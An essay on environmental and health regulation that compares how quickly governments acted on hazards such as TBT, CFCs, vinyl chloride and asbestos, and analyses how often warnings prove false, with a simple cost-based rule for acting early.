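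The DBCP workers in California also had a union that could reach the head of OSHA, unlike banana workers in Central America. Bingham and Monforton report that spraying continued there after the United States suspended DBCP, from containers whose English labels did not warn about sterility. By the 1990s, tens of thousands of plantation workers in Latin America, the Philippines, Africa and elsewhere had allegedly suffered reproductive harm. The evidence was the same in both places, so weak science cannot explain why spraying continued in Central America.

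Tributyltin (TBT) harmed an established industry, oyster farming, as well as wildlife. Boat owners used paint containing TBT to keep their hulls free of barnacles and weed, which slow a boat and raise its fuel bill. In 1970 researchers noticed female snails growing male sexual organs in Arcachon Bay, on the French Atlantic coast. The condition, called imposex, nearly wiped out one snail species there. Santillo, Johnston and Langston, in *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, doubt that France would have done much if TBT had harmed only the snails, because this species preys on oysters and farmers regarded it as a pest.

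From 1976 few oyster larvae survived, and some adults grew ball-shaped shells that made them impossible to sell. By 1981 annual production had fallen from 10,000–15,000 tonnes to 3,000. In 1982 France banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres, before anyone had published a reliable survey of TBT in the bay's water. (The European Environment Agency's second volume dates the ban to 1984.) Many boat owners were local and wanted the oyster industry to survive, which probably helped compliance. Commercial oyster farming resumed in the mid-1980s.

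David Gee lists the French ban as precautionary, whereas Santillo and colleagues say none of the action on TBT was precautionary. France acted before it had proof of the cause, but the harm had been obvious for six years, so the case is a better example of a quick response to losses than of foresight.

In Britain, where attempts to introduce the same oyster had failed, the government first set a target in 1985 of 20 nanograms of TBT per litre of water, though female dogwhelks, a common shore snail, become sterile at 3 to 5 nanograms. Imposex was so specific to TBT and similar compounds that the snails could be used to detect them, and a study of dogwhelks in south-west England was particularly influential. In 1987 the government banned retail sales of the paint for small boats.

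Large ships kept using TBT much longer. It saved their owners fuel, the known victims offshore were mostly whelks, and an effective ban needed agreement in the International Maritime Organization. As late as 1994, its environment committee decided no further controls were necessary. A global ban on TBT on large vessels took effect in 2008, according to OSPAR (2014), the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic. OSPAR (2022) found a marked improvement in the reproductive condition of marine snails since its 2010 report.

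### The ozone layer and the search for substitutes

Governments first acted to protect the ozone layer when they had neither organised victims nor a single known injury. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light, as IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

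- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine to start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

CFCs were easiest to replace in aerosol cans, because manufacturers could use other propellants, pumps or roll-ons. The United States banned CFC propellants in 1978, four years after the warning. In 1979, the European Community chose a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*. Progress then slowed. Refrigerators, air conditioners and foams still depended on CFCs, and around 1980 DuPont, the largest producer, scaled back its search for substitutes because further regulation looked unlikely.

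In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole. The discovery came from ground measurements because satellite analysts had set aside their own readings.

DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs in 1986. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. The Open University points out that governments acted before anyone had evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs, and that some negotiators say the hole played little part in the agreement. That evidence soon arrived, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In March 1989 European ministers accepted a complete phase-out. Farman, in *Halocarbons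 and Stratospheric Ozone*, attributes the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so a company could sell them in quantity only if the law restricted CFCs, ideally in every country. A large firm with good laboratories could expect to do well in that new market. It is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the science and the threat of stricter American rules, but it gave DuPont, the main producer, much less reason to fight regulation than asbestos makers had.

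The first substitutes also damaged ozone, though less, and the European Environment Agency suspects that governments tolerated them too readily. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced them, do not damage the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Countries agreed in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too.

The ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to 王's Xinhua report *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026). The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials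 could delay full recovery by up to a decade. The next assessment, WMO/UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), also examines how injecting particles into the stratosphere would affect ozone.

### Lock-in

The European Environment Agency describes CFCs, asbestos, PCBs and leaded petrol as technological monopolies. When one product serves almost a whole market, engineers design equipment around it and few people work on alternatives.

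A firm that has already paid for a factory has less reason to switch to a safer product. Suppose a hazardous product costs £9 a unit, of which £3 pays for the factory and £6 for running it, while a safer product costs £8 in total. A firm starting from nothing would choose the safer product. A firm that has already built the first factory compares £6 with £8 and carries on until the factory wears out. If each unit also causes £4 of harm to other people, the full cost of carrying on is £10, and society would gain from an immediate switch. But the firm does not pay the £4, so its price stays low and makers of the safer product struggle to find customers. The European Environment Agency thinks such low prices kept technically better substitutes for asbestos, CFCs and PCBs off the market for too long.

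PVC was also a huge business, but its makers could keep both the product and their factories. Treating the plastic with steam removed 99 per cent of the leftover vinyl chloride. Industry had predicted that a limit of 1 ppm would cost up to $90 billion and 2 million jobs, but a later analysis put the cost of compliance at $278 million. Britain had only about a dozen plants making vinyl chloride or PVC. Clutterbuck contrasts vinyl chloride with trichloroethylene, a related solvent that would have been much harder to control because every engineering shop in the country used it.

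OSHA took ten years to limit benzene to 1 ppm, the same limit it set for vinyl chloride. Benzene was in petrol and in many workplaces, and the leukaemia it caused also occurred in people who had never worked with it. In January 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the vinyl chloride limit even though the facts lay "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge", whereas the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's first benzene rule.

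Having a substitute is not enough to bring early action on a hazard. There was an alternative to lead as a petrol additive from the beginning, but the companies selling lead had little reason to use it.

### Insurers and liability

Insurers have a financial interest in noticing hazards early, but those that were wary of asbestos by 1918 did not stay cautious as the evidence grew. The European Environment Agency says this later cost the industry billions of dollars.

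Part of the explanation may be that these were different kinds of insurance. The firms that refused to cover asbestos workers sold life insurance, so they had to pay when a worker died young. Most of the later losses came from policies that protected companies against lawsuits. Few asbestos victims sued before the 1970s, so an insurer looking at past claims in 1950 would have seen little to worry about. Insurers who price a policy from recent claims will miss a disease that takes 40 years to appear.

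Liability works best when harm appears quickly and has an obvious cause. Soffritti and colleagues argue that executives respond much more to the prospect of regulation, lawsuits and lost customers than to conscience. But those fears also encourage secrecy. The vinyl chloride companies worried that news of the bone disease would turn the public against PVC food packaging. Liability may therefore speed up the response once a hazard is public but make firms slower to reveal it.

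Another option is an assurance bond, a deposit that a company pays in advance and gets back if no harm appears. The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume supports the idea. A bond would not depend on victims proving their case decades later, though someone would have to set its size before knowing what might go wrong.

### Comparing the cases

The delays in the table start at the first published sign of harm. For TBT, that sign was the deformed snails of 1970, although nobody yet knew the cause. "Unclear" means the histories give too little information to judge.

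| Case | Distinctive injury | Organised victims | Substitute or cheap fix | Independent evidence | Pressure from liability | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in American aerosols | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 4 |
| TBT on small boats in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 12 |
| CFCs worldwide | Ozone hole, from 1985 | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | 13 |
| DBCP in the United States | Partly | Yes | Unclear | From 1977 | Unclear | 16 |
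| DES in the United States | Yes, from 1971 | No | None needed | Yes | Unclear | 18 |
| Vinyl chloride in the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 25 |
| TBT on large ships | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | 38 |
| Leaded petrol | No | No | Yes | From 1965 | Unclear | About 50 |
| Asbestos in Britain | Yes, from 1960 | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Late | 86 |
| Benzene in the United States | No | By 1977 | For some uses | Yes | Unclear | 90 |

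No single condition separates the fast cases from the slow ones. Mesothelioma was almost as clear a sign of asbestos exposure as angiosarcoma was of vinyl chloride exposure, but Britain did not effectively restrict asbestos until 24 years after the South African report of 1960. A distinctive injury seems to lead to quick action mainly when someone with influence has suffered it, or when the remedy is cheap.

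The period may matter as much as anything in the table. All the faster responses came after 1970, when the United States had just created OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency and the public was becoming more worried about chemicals. Asbestos and benzene had already been injuring people for 70 years by then, so their delays were bound to be longer. The slow progress on benzene after 1977 suggests the period is only part of the explanation.

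The ten cases in the table can suggest why governments acted sooner on some hazards, but they are too few to prove it, and the European Environment Agency chose most of them for other reasons. The five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so ten cases leave most combinations unobserved. A proper test would need a list of hazards chosen without regard to how governments responded, including any that caused rare injuries and were ignored anyway.

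## How often warnings turn out to be false

Nearly all the warnings described so far proved true, because the European Environment Agency mostly chose hazards that scientists had already confirmed. Anyone judging a new warning also needs to know how often warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 complaints of needless regulation and accepted only four. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, examined 31 health warnings and judged about two in five false. The results differ mainly because the two studies started from different lists.

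### Eighty-eight complaints about regulation

The 88 cases first appeared in a 2007 paper by Hansen and colleagues. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books. One was *Facts versus fears*, an American publication whose supporters had declined to submit their strongest examples to the agency's first volume. Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 of the 88 cases and accept two of those as false alarms.

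A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change scale, on which high confidence starts at 67 per cent. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but a decision to do more research did not.

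The researchers took their evidence first from international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then from national agencies, and from journal articles only if neither had reviewed the subject. If expert panels disagreed, the researchers usually did not call the alarm false.

These rules make it harder to call a warning false than true. A risk counted as real if there was evidence that a hazard existed and that people or nature were exposed to it, whereas a warning counted as a false positive only if there was high confidence that there was no harm. Such confidence is rare. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer. A harmless product that comes under suspicion may therefore stay "undecided" for decades.

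Hansen and Tickner print a verdict beside each case. Counting the rows gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
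| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

"Defined too narrowly" means that critics dismissed one possible harm and overlooked another. For example, some critics called the halt in American nuclear construction an overreaction to fears of accidents and radiation. Hansen and Tickner reply that radioactive waste and high costs were also good reasons to stop building, and that orders for new plants had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

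The verdict of "undecided" on BSE and its human form is plainly out of date. The agency had used BSE as an example of a false negative in 2001, and almost all of the 178 British deaths from the human form had occurred by 2013.

### How the rate depends on the denominator

Four cases in 88 is 5 per cent, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". But the 88 include alarms that no government acted on, which could never have qualified, and a large group on which the evidence was still unclear. Leaving out different groups changes the rate a great deal:

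| Counted as false | Counted in total | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 accepted cases | All 88 complaints | 5% |
| The 4 accepted cases | The 32 settled cases (28 real, 4 false) | 13% |
| The 4, plus all 11 unregulated alarms | 43 | At most 35% |
| The 4, plus all unregulated and undecided cases | 75 | At most 63% |

The 13 per cent is the fairest of these figures for cases with a clear answer. It does not strictly measure how often regulation was mistaken, because a case could count as a real risk even if no government had regulated it.

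The 35 per cent figure overstates how many warnings were false, because some of the alarms listed as unregulated were right. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that American women used in the early 1970s, caused serious infections and several deaths. Hansen and Tickner list it as unregulated, which describes only what governments did.

The share of warnings that were false depends mostly on the 32 undecided cases. It would be 5 per cent (4 of 75) if all of them and all the unregulated alarms proved real, and 63 per cent if they all proved false. Some undecided cases have become clearer since 2013. A review for the WHO concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. The evidence on Teflon has strengthened the warning, at least for PFAS, the chemicals used to make it, which American regulators began to limit in drinking water in 2024. Counting phones as false,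 and Teflon and BSE as real, would give 5 false warnings among 35 settled cases, or 14 per cent.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

The largest of the four accepted cases began at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where soldiers fell ill with respiratory infections in January 1976. Most had that winter's ordinary flu. But on 10 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified a different virus in samples from some of the soldiers. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. One infected soldier had died after a forced march.

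David Sencer was the CDC's director in 1976. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that blood tests showed the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits. Investigators found no sign that the recruits had been near pigs, and people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus.

Several theories about influenza also pointed to a pandemic. Some scientists thought big epidemics came about every 11 years, and the last three had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Others thought dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. A new strain also tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. The CDC had little time to decide because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the coming season's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters as usual, they could not restart production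 for months.

In March the government's advisory committee on immunisation recommended vaccinating the whole population. One member wanted to make the vaccine but store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to some accounts that Hansen and Tickner cite, Sencer and a few members discussed this only during a break. They rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began.

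On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of leading scientists, who voted unanimously for the programme. He then asked Congress for $135 million. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. Some of the scientists felt he had made up his mind before the meeting.

Two studies soon suggested that the virus was milder than people feared. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and that mass vaccination was unnecessary. An American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The British trial was too small to rule out a dangerous epidemic, but the results were a good reason to revisit the option of storing the vaccine. Sencer said that officials reconsidered the programme three times.

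Then the manufacturers refused to release any vaccine unless the government covered claims for side effects. The government agreed, and Sencer and Millar think that many people took this as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. When vaccination finally began in the autumn, the programme reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. (Hansen and Tickner give 40 million.)

#### Injuries and costs

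Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The syndrome had affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December.

*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate that the 1976 vaccine raised the risk of the syndrome 7.6-fold and caused about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. With 40 to 45 million people vaccinated, that means 400 to 450 extra cases. Between 3 and 10 per cent of patients with the syndrome die, and a fifth still cannot walk after six months. If patients in 1976 fared about the same, the vaccine killed roughly 12 to 45 people and left 80 to 90 unable to walk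 for at least six months.

The 1976 vaccine seems to have been unusual. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports combined estimates that later flu vaccines raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome by 15 to 22 per cent, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. Influenza itself raises the risk several times more than vaccination does, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. If the epidemic had come, the vaccine might therefore have prevented more cases of the syndrome than it caused.

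The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and legal and administrative expenses probably brought the cost of the lawsuits to about $100 million. The total was around $225 million. By comparison, the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people and cost $3.9 billion.

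#### Whether the decision was a mistake

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew in March 1976. Sencer and Millar go further, saying the government was wise to put protecting the public first. But they accept that starting vaccination on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate. Sencer is not a neutral judge, since the next health secretary dismissed him in February 1977.

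Much of the disagreement comes from treating ordering the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. The government had to order the vaccine in the spring or go without, but it did not have to start injecting people until the autumn. By then nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. Waiting for a second outbreak would still have carried a risk, because influenza can spread faster than a country can vaccinate. But the officials could have given the vaccine first to old and sick people, who had the most to gain, and watched for side effects before offering it to everyone.

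### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats. In 1977 the United States required products containing it to carry a warning label. Scientists later found that the way it causes cancer in rats does not seem to apply to people, and the government removed the requirement. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known this in 1977, and that labelling was a reasonable response. It was also mild, since people could still buy saccharin.

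Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill bacteria and insects. American regulators approved it for bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A 1981 WHO review found that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe, and American approvals resumed. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner call the warning about irradiation a false positive only for consumers' health, because they could not rule out dangers to workers. They also think better hygiene could prevent many of the same infections.

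After Southern corn leaf blight devastated the American corn crop in 1970, the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant more corn in 1971 to make up for the expected losses. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different.

The warnings about swine flu and corn blight were mistaken forecasts about real diseases. The warnings about saccharin and irradiated food are closer to what people usually mean by false alarms, because later evidence largely cleared both products.

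### False alarms without regulation

A false alarm can do harm even if no government acts on it. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* of 12 children with bowel problems, most of whom had autism. Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Children get the vaccine at about the age when autism becomes noticeable, so in a large population many cases will follow vaccination by chance. With only 12 children and no comparison group, the study could not show whether the timing was more than chance.

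Several large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. *The Lancet* retracted the paper that had suggested one in 2010, six years after ten of its authors withdrew their support for that interpretation. Health agencies had recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner list the scare as an unregulated alarm. But fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner note that a later mumps outbreak mostly affected young adults who had missed the MMR programme because it began only in 1988. The scare was therefore not to blame for that outbreak, but it was still dangerous because it left children unprotected against measles.

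Researchers corrected other false leads before much damage was done. One study linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, and another linked the pesticide DDT to breast cancer. Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, note that neither study claimed to have proved a cause. Further studies soon made both links look unlikely.

Blair and colleagues were responding to other epidemiologists, who had argued that epidemiology is particularly prone to false positives. They object that a handful of examples cannot establish a rate. The same objection applies to the agency's histories. Blair and colleagues also argue that poor records usually lead studies to underestimate harm rather than exaggerate it. In their example, a hazard raises lung cancer by 50 per cent, but a study that misclassifies a fifth of the exposed workers and a fifth of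 the others finds an increase of only about 20 per cent, which is easy to dismiss.

Some warnings that look mistaken now were reasonable when people made them. In 1945 the US Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of two cities, planning to compare tooth decay there with decay in other cities over ten years. Dentists pressed for wider use, and the service agreed before the ten years were up. By 1951 the main American dental and medical associations had endorsed fluoridation. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, calls this early approval reckless because the safety evidence was little more than crude comparisons between towns. Sensible critics had trouble getting a hearing in the 1950s, partly because other opponents claimed that fluoride rotted garden hoses and encouraged communism. The case for safety was stronger by the 1990s.

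### Disputes over the count

Cox thought that counting false positives was an excellent idea but that the researchers had counted badly. In his view, they labelled many risks "real" without evidence that anyone had suffered harm or could have. He objected, for example, that they took regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as the true values and treated statistical associations as known causes. They also treated a company's contamination of its own product, presumably the benzene in Perrier water, as evidence that a risk was real. Criteria like these could lead to a non-existent risk being classified as real, which alone might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

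With only 32 settled cases, misclassifying a few could change the rate of false warnings a great deal. If seven of the 28 cases counted as real risks were in fact undecided, the rate would rise from 4 in 32 (12.5 per cent) to 4 in 25 (16 per cent). If those seven were false, it would be 11 in 32 (34 per cent).

Hansen and colleagues published a response in the same issue of the journal, and Hansen and Tickner returned to the subject in 2013. They agree that classifying the cases takes judgement and that other researchers might reach slightly different totals. But they say that their method is open enough for others to repeat, and that the large number of cases gives them confidence in the main result. A large number of cases does not correct for criteria that are consistently biased in one direction, which was Cox's complaint. Their openness is a better defence, because readers can check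 each verdict. Many of the 28 are hard to dispute, including PCBs, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, but the flavouring monosodium glutamate is much more debatable.

In a comment on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, objected that the study counted an alarm as a false positive only if a government had acted on it. This is a weak objection to a study of regulation, but a good one to using the study to show that false alarms are rare, as the agency did in its conclusions.

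The group also objected that "high confidence" was the authors' own subjective judgement. It was particularly annoyed to find genetically modified crops among the undecided cases. The objection has some force, because a determined campaign can keep a question open after most scientists have answered it. Companies can do the same with a real hazard, as cigarette makers did. (The group wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner list the MMR scare as undecided.)

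Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. But they also suggest that regulators make few such mistakes because courts, industry and official procedures require them to have strong evidence before acting. If so, the low count of false positives partly reflects those requirements. Governments that acted on weaker evidence would catch more real hazards but also regulate more harmless products, and the 88 cases cannot show how many more of each.

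The list may also be missing some cases. *The Use of Preliminary Scientific Evidence in Public Health* describes a later scare over XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. Blood services had adopted a policy of acting on preliminary evidence after HIV and hepatitis C spread through transfusions. The policy worked well for variant CJD, but it encouraged precautions against XMRV before anyone had confirmed the findings.

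### Mazur's thirty-one controversies

Mazur started with warnings instead of complaints about regulation, taking 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 from a collection Edward Lawless published in 1977. They included the drug thalidomide, DDT, asbestos, X-rays and the sweetener cyclamate, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). Mazur chose old cases because scientists had already had decades to settle them, and many of the verdicts had changed since 1977.

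Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the 31 warnings were judged true and 13, or 42 per cent, false. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, so few would be compatible with an actual rate of false warnings anywhere from about 25 to 60 per cent.

Mazur then looked for signs that people could have noticed at the time:

- Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a campaign group.
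- They were more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health threats.
- Heavy or sensational coverage made no difference. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest.

The first two signs make sense. A scientist who comes across a hazard during other work has less reason to exaggerate it than a campaigner looking for support, and a frightened public may see danger in an ambiguous report. But Mazur found these patterns by searching 31 cases, so they may fit those cases better than new ones.

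Anyone who strictly followed Mazur's signs would have given less weight to two important warnings. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned many Americans against DDT, from outside any research institution. It also appeared soon after two other alarms, a true one over thalidomide and one that Mazur considers false, over cranberries with traces of weedkiller. Britain's first warning about asbestos came from Lucy Deane, a government inspector.

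Sorting warnings into true and false also hides how many are partly right. Carson was right about birds, but DDT's suspected link with breast cancer did not hold up. The National Academies point out that real decisions are rarely so clear-cut. *Health Scares* lists hormone replacement therapy as a scare, while Hansen and Tickner count its link with breast cancer as a real risk. Both can be right, because people can fear a real danger more than it warrants.

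### Why neither figure applies to the next warning

Hansen and Tickner asked how often complaints of needless regulation pass a strict test, while Mazur asked how often publicised American warnings about technology proved true.

Finding only four false positives in the lists made by critics of regulation is impressive if the critics picked their strongest examples, since we might then expect a higher share of false positives in their lists than in regulation as a whole. They had every reason to pick that way, but they may have chosen cases for political reasons or because an industry had complained loudly, and they could not list mistakes that nobody had noticed. Mazur's list includes only warnings that became public controversies, so it leaves out those that experts quietly confirmed or dropped.

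Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book for seven of the 88 cases they list, and accept none of the seven as a regulatory false positive. One of these is the cranberry alarm, which they call undecided.

The share of false warnings also depends on how many of the suspected products are dangerous in the first place. *A precautionary public health protection strategy* compares early studies of a hazard to medical screening tests, most of whose positive results can be false. If *p* is the share of products that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous products that draw a warning, and *f* the share of safe ones that do, then:

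share of warnings that are false = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*]

Suppose researchers test 100 products, of which 10 are dangerous, and their test flags 80 per cent of dangerous products and 10 per cent of safe ones. They will issue 8 true warnings and 9 false ones, so 53 per cent of the warnings will be false. If 50 of the 100 products are dangerous, the same test gives 40 true warnings and 5 false ones, so only 11 per cent will be false. Applying a second, independent and equally accurate test to the 17 warnings in the first example would leave on average 6.4 true warnings and 0.9 false ones, reducing the false share from 53 to 12 per cent.

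The general rate of false warnings is therefore only a starting point for judging a new warning. A warning about a chemical that closely resembles a known poison should start with more credibility than one about a product picked at random, and both should gain or lose credibility as other researchers repeat the work.

### Warnings that look false because people heeded them

False alarms are also difficult to count because a true warning can look like one if people act on it and prevent the harm. The harm doesn't occur in either case, so its absence doesn't show whether the precaution was necessary.

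Manufacturers add nitrites to bacon and other cured meat to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can turn into nitrosamines, which cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical that blocks nitrosamines. They did not ban nitrites, because a ban might have brought back botulism. Within a year after inspections began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Over about twenty years, the nitrite left in cured meat fell by four-fifths.

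*Facts versus fears* later called the alarm over nitrites one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times, but Hansen and Tickner see it as an example of sensible management. The lack of an epidemic does not settle the argument, since nobody can identify the people who avoided cancer because of the new rules. The stronger evidence for Hansen and Tickner's view is that nitrosamines cause cancer and the rules greatly reduced them.

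Critics in the 1990s also said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a federal research programme found no known damage in most forests, but it did find harm to spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. It warned that the damage could spread if pollution did not fall. Someone who looked only at the healthy forests could have concluded that the warning was false. The recovery of the ozone layer could be misread in a similar way, but it began because governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying it.

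Supporters of a mistaken warning can always use the same reasoning and say that nothing happened because everyone took precautions. To check this claim, researchers need to look at places that took no precautions, or measure whether the precautions reduced anything harmful. The claim fails the first test for swine flu, because about four in five Americans never had the vaccine, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody.

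## What waiting costs and what acting too soon costs

A government that cannot yet tell whether a warning is true can still compare two mistakes: restricting a safe product and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. The European Environment Agency argued in 2013 that the second mistake is worse. If a government restricts a product while researching it and the research clears the product, the government can lift the restriction, and people have gone without the product's benefits for some years. If the government orders only the research and the hazard proves real, some of the damage may already be permanent, as with lost species, persistent chemical or radioactive contamination, and climate change. The agency concluded that more false alarms would be "a price that is well worth paying".

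This is a good reason to treat permanent harms differently, but it leaves open how likely a hazard must be before a government acts.

### A rule for acting early

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *L* the total harm it would then do, *r* the share of that harm that only immediate action can prevent, and *C* the cost of acting now. Waiting costs *r* × *L* if the hazard is real and nothing if it is not, which averages out at *p* × *r* × *L*. A government should therefore act now when

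*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a restriction costs £1 billion and the hazard would do £20 billion of harm, half of which the government could still prevent after waiting for better evidence. Then *C* = 1, *L* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, so the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10 per cent. If the probability that the warning is true is 15 per cent, waiting costs £1.5 billion on average and acting costs £1 billion, so acting is the better choice even though the warning will probably prove false.

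The agency's asymmetry enters the rule through *r*. Long latency and persistent chemicals raise *r*, because past exposure goes on harming people after a ban. If a government can repair or prevent most of the harm later, *r* is low and waiting makes sense even when the harm is serious. Harm expansion also changes the threshold, which is 5 per cent if the true harm is £40 billion.

The agency describes the harm from a false alarm as a delay in enjoying a product's benefits. But a precaution may also injure people, and those injuries can be as permanent as the ones it was meant to prevent, as they were for some recipients of the swine flu vaccine. If the restriction in the example also does £2 billion of harm, its full cost is £3 billion and the threshold rises to 30 per cent.

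Governments can also be slow to lift a restriction, as American regulators were with irradiated food. Suppose the £1 billion is the cost of the restriction until the research is finished, but a needless restriction would stay in place until it had cost £3 billion. The government should then act only if 10*p* is greater than *p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is true if *p* is above 25 per cent.

| Change to the example | Probability needed to justify acting now |
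|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Only immediate action can prevent 90% of the harm | 5.6% |
| Only immediate action can prevent 10% of the harm | 50% |
| The restriction itself does £2 billion of harm | 30% |
| A needless restriction would cost £3 billion before anyone lifted it | 25% |

Officials rarely know any of these numbers well, and the people who supply them may have a stake in the answer. The PVC industry predicted that the American limit on vinyl chloride would cost over 300 times what a later analysis found. The rule also adds up costs regardless of who bears them, so it would count a pound of lost profit the same as a pound of harm to a worker. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide if a society could not recover from the worst outcome.

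### What a later ban cost the Netherlands

The cost of a restriction usually comes soon and falls on people who can say how much they will pay, whereas the cost of waiting comes later and is spread out. The European Environment Agency pointed out this imbalance in 2001, but its first volume has few figures for the cost of waiting, the best of which is in the asbestos chapter.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a ban in 1965, when most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. That is about 65 per cent of the 52,600 victims and 61 per cent of the 67 billion guilders in costs that the Dutch government forecast for 1969 to 2030.

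The estimate comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which was campaigning on the subject, and Gee and Greenberg do not explain how the savings were calculated. The proportion is plausible, though, because European imports of asbestos peaked in the mid-1970s, so a large part of the exposure came after 1965. In the rule's terms, *r* was still about 0.65 after more than eighty years of asbestos use, and the other 18,600 people would have fallen ill anyway.

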